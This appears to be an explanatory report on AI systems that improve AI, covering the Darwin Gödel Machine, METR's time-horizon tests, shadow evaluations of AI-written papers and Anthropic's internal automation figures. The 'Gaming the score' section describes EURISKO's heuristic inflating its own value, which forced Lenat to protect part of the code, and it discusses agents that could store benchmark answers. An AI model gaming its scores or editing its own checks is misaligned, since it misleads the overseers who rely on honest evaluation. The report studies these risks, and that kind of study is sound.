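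Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing as well as on mathematics. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling in data centres, circuit design and kernels for matrix multiplication among its applications. Kernels are small programs that carry out a basic operation on a chip. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is most of the computation in training a neural network. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, so a faster kernel could shorten the training of the next Gemini, which could then power a better AlphaEvolve, though this feedback loop would possibly be very weak.

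A new kernel that cuts training time by 1 per cent shortens a 100-day run to 99 days. If researchers are already doubling the efficiency of AI software every six months, as Eth and Davidson roughly estimate, they make that much progress in less than three days.

If every training run led to another 1 per cent saving, the next would take 98 days, and halving the training time would take 69 runs and nearly 14 years. If the savings never stopped, the ever shorter runs would add up to 10,000 days, so training would in theory become infinitely fast after about 27 years. That is well within fifty years, but it assumes that every run saves another 1 per cent, and a single faster kernel is no evidence of that.

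### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead modifies the agent that makes the improvements. It replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with scores on programming tasks.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. From there, the procedure was:

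1. Put the first agent and its score into an archive.
2. Choose a parent from the archive.
3. Give another language model, OpenAI's o1, the record of a task the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement to the parent's code.
4. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
5. Test the child on a programming benchmark.
6. If the child can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise discard it.
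7. Return to step 2.

A formula sets how likely each agent is to become a parent:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those with few children. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20 per cent if neither has children yet. Once the higher-scoring agent has nine working children while the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being chosen, so the search can always go back to an old design. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects written in Python, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

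After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The 38 per cent was measured on the 50 tasks the system had used to compare agents, and the best of many agents on so few tasks probably owes a little of its score to luck. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, so about a third of the apparent gain was specific to the 50 tasks.

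The improvements resembled features that human engineers had already built into their own agents. The agent could now view part of a file and replace a few words, where before it had to rewrite the whole file. It could also attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt, as in the bug-fixing example at the start of this report. On SWE-bench, the best version of the agent did about as well as the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best commercial agents. On Polyglot, it far outperformed Aider, an agent that its developer had been improving for over a year.

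The language model stayed frozen throughout. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an agent could in principle rewrite its own training program and train a new model, but they left that for later work because of the computing it would need.

### How much did the self-improvement add?

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed or changed. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so improved agents could become parents but did not do the editing. Another had no archive, and each change started from the latest working agent. A third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

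| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The second ablation in the table, in which the original agent made every change, is the most informative for the feedback claim. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half the gain therefore came from ordinary search, in which a fixed agent repeatedly proposed changes and the system saved the results. Letting the improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

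Those extra points suggest that the agents got better at improving themselves. So does the share of children that could still edit code, which was 51 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every change. But the evidence is thin. With 200 tasks, the largest number used for any SWE-bench agent, chance alone would typically move a score near 50 per cent by three or four points. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave fairly consistent scores, averaging 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the ablations would need similar repeats to show how much of the difference is real.

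The archive made a larger difference than the self-editing did. Without the archive, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because one bad edit damaged the agent that had to make the next edit. The version in which each machine just builds its successor, as in Good's argument, did worst in this experiment. But engineers can go back to an earlier design, so the result is a reason for a self-improving system to keep its old versions and no great obstacle to self-improvement.

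An intelligence explosion would also require later rounds to bring larger gains than earlier ones, or at least to take less time. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds doesn't show that either happened. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The agents could not change how the system maintained its archive or chose parents. Several other systems let a program edit more of the process or guide it differently.

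*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes three such systems. Gödel Agent, which slightly predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own code while it is running. Live-SWE-Agent does something similar on a smaller scale, creating and changing its tools during a software task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses a weakness in how the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents. An agent that solves many tasks may still be bad at producing better agents, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. That comes closer to measuring what the proportionality thesis is about, the ability to create more capable successors.

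Hyperagents, a system from 2026, goes further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that produces their edits, and they have improved performance in more than one field. This comes closer to Yampolskiy's standard of getting better at getting better. The best way to judge whether the extra freedom helps much is an ablation like the one above, running the same system once with an editable procedure and once with a fixed one, because a good final score could also come from more search.

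These systems mainly change the code around a language model. Programs that train their own weights have had their clearest success in games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and adjusting its weights after each batch of games, and it became better than any human. But its learning algorithm never changed, and getting better at chess did not help it design a better algorithm.

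In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reported in July that no AI system could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself, although AI had sped up parts of the code used to train models. Investors are funding attempts to build one. Jeff Clune, a senior researcher behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months. Its founders have said little about how they plan to do this.

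### The limits of a fixed model

Zhang and colleagues showed how much the frozen model matters by connecting the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run to other language models without further changes.

| Model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same improved scaffold scored from 33 to 59.5 per cent, depending on the model. Replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7, which people at Anthropic had trained, added 9.5 points with no new edits to the scaffold. With the original scaffold, the newer model did no better than the old one. The benefit of a good model therefore seems to depend on a good scaffold, and vice versa, but a program that can change only the scaffold controls just one of the two.

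The Polyglot results are less encouraging. The scaffold from that run, which had more than doubled the score with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains of about one point are weak evidence for that. They fit at least as well with the idea that many of the edits made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

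Some of the agents' gains carried over to other kinds of task. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent, although Polyglot was not used during its run. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent.

### The need for an automatic score

Each of these loops needs a way to tell a good change from a bad one, preferably without asking a person. Lenat had reached the same conclusion by 1983, when he wrote that a discovery program must be able to carry out its experiments or simulate them. He added that a simulator limits what the program can discover. With a simulator based on Newton's physics, the program might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

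Even when a computer can calculate the score, people may have to work hard to define it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. An evaluator for a mathematical problem may take only a few lines of code, but its author has to anticipate every way a program could score well without solving the problem.

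AI research as a whole is harder to evaluate than a bug fix. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification was the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. If an AI can't tell whether its latest idea is good, self-improvement may stop after one round. Yang also said that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve.

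The time needed to test each change is also a problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced and tested a new agent about every four hours. If the only reliable test of a change were a three-month training run, the same 80 rounds would take 20 years, unless a company had enough chips to run many of them at once. Fifty years would allow 200 rounds. Small experiments that predict the results of large ones would make testing faster, so the dispute over whether researchers can rely on them also matters for self-programming systems.

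### Gaming the score

A search for high scores will also find ways to score highly without doing the job. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created soon had nearly the highest possible value because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a valuable new conjecture. Lenat could not at first see what was so good about it. Heuristics could edit any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program to where the rest could not change it.

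The victories in Traveller relied on something similar, this time with Lenat's approval. Under the tournament's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was happy to use such tricks to win a tournament, but he doubted that they applied much to real naval design.

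In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so an agent could have scored well by storing the answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. Agents developed on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, which is further evidence against stored answers because they would be useless there. Zhang and colleagues still warn that if a benchmark omits something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the omission worse with each generation.

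Keeping the evaluator out of the program's reach prevents the kind of tampering EURISKO's heuristic did. It doesn't close loopholes in the test itself, like the one in the crew rule, and people must still write harder tests as the agents improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves every task can no longer become a parent, because the benchmark could not show any improvement in its children.

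## Tests of AI on AI research tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks measure programming, which is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose a question, design experiments, run them on expensive chips and work out what the results mean. Evaluators test how much of this AI can do by giving agents research tasks under fixed conditions and, where possible, giving people the same tasks. Agents now do very well when a computer can score the result, but they have done much worse in the few tests of open research, where experts have to judge the answer.

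### Engineering problems with a score

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems. A computer scores every attempt, and both agents and human experts work under time limits (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Most experts can make some progress on a problem in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

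Agents scored higher than the experts when both had little time, but fell behind when both had a lot. The agents' early lead probably came from writing code much faster than people, but the experts made better use of the extra hours. Those agents are long out of date, but the comparison is still a useful warning that the same agent can score above or below an expert depending on the time limit.

Anthropic runs a similar test whenever it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

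Anthropic describes this as going from very helpful to superhuman in under a year. That seems fair for a few hours' work on this task, though Anthropic gives no figure for what a person could achieve in a month. It also warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was and does not carry over to real training.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how much the starting code can matter. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six AI models to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. A different model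 achieved the 52-fold speed-up, but these gains were probably smaller mainly because the volunteers had already found most of the large savings. Engineers at AI companies have also spent years optimising their training code, so an agent working on it is more likely to make it a few per cent faster than 52 times faster.

METR also estimated what people would have achieved for the same money. It estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed would take a person about 16 hours, at a cost of $2,500, and found that most of the time went on ideas that failed. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4 per cent, well above the best agent's 1.5 per cent. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person do equally well the "expenditure horizon", and the highest it found was $3,300. As in RE-Bench, agents did better on small budgets and people on large ones, though the estimate of human cost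 is very uncertain.

More searching may change that. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company, in which agents ran a large-scale automated search on the same contest and beat the company's human baseline.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A 52-fold speed-up on one problem and a 1.5 per cent gain on another are hard to combine into a trend. METR's solution, which it introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is to rate every task by how long it takes a person. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated rate of success, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

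1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a computer scores the results. Reviewers then check for attempts that gamed the score.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
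4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a chance of one half.

The curve has this form, where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model's 95 per cent horizon would be about two minutes, although METR would need many more short tasks to measure such a high success rate properly.

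Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that the headline figures don't address reliability. He is right that nobody would hire an engineer who failed half the time. But METR finds much the same trend at 80 per cent as at 50. Going by the gap for Opus 4.5, if both horizons double every four months, the 80 per cent horizon reaches any given length about 14 months after the 50 per cent horizon, which is a short delay on a scale of fifty years. In research, how much failure matters also depends on whether somebody can easily tell good results from bad ones. An agent that speeds up a program in half its attempts is very useful if a computer can identify and discard the failures.

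The five hours in a "five-hour horizon" refer to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon does not mean that an agent can do half of everything a person does in five hours, because the tasks tested are mostly about software. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so an engineer who knows the code well might finish a "five-hour" task much sooner.

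### The trend to 2026

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | not given |

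The first four rows come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. These rows are approximate because METR corrected a modelling mistake in March. According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The measured speed of the trend depends partly on the tasks used. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same.

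METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To locate a model's 50 per cent point, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the model as well as many that it can do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so they gave little evidence of where its ability ended. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is so wide that the apparent jump from earlier models could be partly noise.

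Task length would have to double about seven times to go from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year. That would take 1.7 years at the fastest of METR's three rates and 3.7 years at the slowest. This two-year difference matters little to a fifty-year forecast, which depends far more on whether an agent that can finish year-long tasks of METR's kind could also do a year of research.

### Longer and messier tasks

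METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and real work often has neither. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences that METR's paper acknowledged: the tasks don't involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In the 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

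That figure describes models from early 2025 at the latest, so it gives a poor idea of what agents can do now. But there is still a gap between passing a test and doing useful work. METR reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine used SWE-bench to choose its best agents, so some of its measured improvement may have come from changes that maintainers would reject.

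In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), having added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months. The exponential trend had therefore continued beyond the length of the earlier tasks.

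The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is METR's own research, so the models' failure at it is direct evidence about the research claim, at least for one kind of research.

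How companies train their models may explain much of the difference. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led a model to successful answers, and it works well when a computer can check those answers immediately, as with code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Epoch AI found that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

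### Developers with and without AI

Time horizons compare agents with people who work alone, but most researchers use AI as a tool. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. It randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task, so that a difference in average times would show the effect of AI.

AI slowed the developers down, though they believed it had sped them up. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a short web summary, gives the slowdown as 19 per cent, so a 100-minute job would take 119 minutes. The developers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. The result is weak evidence about today's models, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic mentions METR's research on such overestimates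 when it reports what its employees say about their productivity.

A follow-up study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggested that newer models make developers considerably faster. However, METR no longer considers the method reliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld particular tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

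This selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her two and a half of the ten hours. But if she leaves the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, it will find no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its data show.

Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Three tasks that each take 90 minutes side by side are all finished in 90 minutes. Done one after another at an hour each, they would take three hours, even though the recorded time per task would be shorter. METR has since been looking at other evidence, including records of what agents do as they work.

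Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the speed of software development. The feedback claim is about how much faster AI improves, and that also depends on experiments.

### Agents that do their own experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which AI agents designed all their own experiments. They worked on a problem from AI safety, which is whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. To study this, researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and measure how well it does. The lowest expected result is the weak model's own performance, and the highest is the strong model's performance when it is trained on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between these two results that it recovers.

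If the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the properly trained strong model gets 80, for instance, a method that reaches 70 has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, which in this example would mean getting 64.6 per cent of questions right. Anthropic's agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97 per cent of the gap, which would mean getting 79.4 per cent right.

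The agents had far more working time than the researchers. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, while two people might work 80 hours in a week. The comparison is therefore a poor test of who is the better researcher, but a company that wants results may not care how many hours its agents need. A more serious limitation is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

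A later study, from August 2026, tested AI agents as automated alignment researchers. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The agents succeeded on ten well-defined problems, which makes it less likely that agents' success depends on a lucky choice of problem.

### The shadow evaluations

Open-ended research has no scoring rule, so some developers of AI research systems have submitted papers written by these systems to scientific conferences. Peer reviewers accepted a few, but conference reviews are erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance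 of getting at least one accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave an agent the central question of each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agent could not look up the findings because they were unpublished. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

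The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

Both authors rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. But the agents had done the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

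The research went wrong early, although the original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, it tried six approaches on small or artificial data and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

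The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and they finished with more than half of their language-model budgets unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

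To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, the team repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a dataset with a real change, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise it did little better. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

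### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence about how often an agent would succeed. If agents could write an acceptable paper for half of all such questions, they would still fail on both a quarter of the time. Even with a success rate of 77 per cent, they would fail on both about one time in 20. The low scores and the reviewers' comments add some evidence of a lower success rate, because they show that the papers were not near misses. But both questions came from one kind of empirical research, and agents might do better on questions that need less originality.

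The test also had no human comparison. The original papers took months, and nobody knows what a good researcher would have produced from the same question in six days. RE-Bench, though narrow, gave people and agents the same time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a good reason to doubt that these two papers would have passed with more time, but it doesn't show that a person would have passed in six days.

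The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team's own paper discloses that some core members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

With these reservations, the contrast with the weak-supervision experiment suggests that clear scores may help agents do research. In that experiment, the agents could tell from a score after each attempt whether they were closer to the goal. Without such a score, an agent has to decide whether a failed experiment means that the idea is bad or that the test was too small, and the agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly decided too soon. But Anthropic's agents also had a larger budget, many parallel workers and a different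 problem, which could also explain the contrast. A better test would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a scoring rule and once without.

AI reviewers might eventually supply the missing score. If they can reliably recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts to train better researchers. The shadow evaluations can't show whether AI reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time.

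### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale but with more cases. It collected 129 points in its employees' work with Claude at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to each point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

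The 64 per cent does not mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every moment in research were one of these two kinds, the model would win more than half the time overall only if people chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent between the older and newer models is better evidence, because both faced the same moments, though an AI judged the results in both cases.

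Choosing a next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing whether to abandon a week's work. How much the larger decisions matter depends on what drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents can already do much of the work, and human judgement would limit the pace only where it is still needed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Tests with set tasks can't settle this, because the people who design them decide in advance how much judgement each task will need.

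## What is observed inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies use AI for whatever parts of their work it can help with, including research for the next model. Anthropic has published figures on how much code its Claude models write, how much research they lead and how productive its staff feel. But the forecast is about how fast AI improves, and a company can have AI write most of its code without improving its models any faster. In November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR published an attempt to measure the improvement itself.

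### Code written by AI

Tom's Hardware reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May, up from 26 per cent six months before. Nobody had audited these figures, as Tom's Hardware points out, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public, when it had an interest in looking impressive.

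The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress. If an engineer writes 1,000 useful lines a week and AI adds 4,000 that nobody needs, AI writes 80 per cent of the code but the software is no better. Code per engineer has the same weakness. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in that figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

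Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold rise implies about uplift, which is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Assuming that the new lines of code are as good and as concise as those from before 2025, he found that the uplift from coding agents alone was above 2 in every standard economic model he tried.

In a simple model of such a calculation, a researcher's output is code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), where other work includes reading, planning and interpreting results. Eight times the code with the same other work doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the new code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa's result therefore depends heavily on his assumption about quality. He presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but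 no second human did.

Even a correct figure for uplift would not measure the speed of AI progress, because a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

### The research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development it has automated. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 3, AI collaborates with people, and at level 4, it leads a task from start to finish under supervision. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering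 at the company at any one time.

This is better evidence than a count of lines of code, because it covers research as well as programming and distinguishes helping with a task from leading it. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may misjudge how much of a task another copy of itself did.

The 26 per cent figure is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led minor tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. It could be much larger if Claude also sped up the work on which it only collaborated, which was most of the total.

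According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That date is a goal and doesn't show what OpenAI's AI does now.

### What employees report

A company can also ask its staff how much AI helps them, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools made them three times as fast at the median but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. For example, a researcher who can now make ten charts in the time that one used to take may have needed only one.

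The same participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 estimate relies on their memory of how much AI helped them a year earlier. In METR's randomised trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI had just made them faster or slower, so the trend in these estimates is only weak evidence of a trend in productivity.

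In February 2026, Anthropic used one of its own surveys to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

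By October, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive at their own work. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees voted by adding an emoji to a message, and that METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

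### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

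*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the material METR could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key employees, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no chance to do so.

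The scores for unreleased models were especially useful. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, and its employees were already using its internal models while the public still had older ones. To put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, METR dated each one by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it.

### Nearly twice the earlier rate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the newer rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

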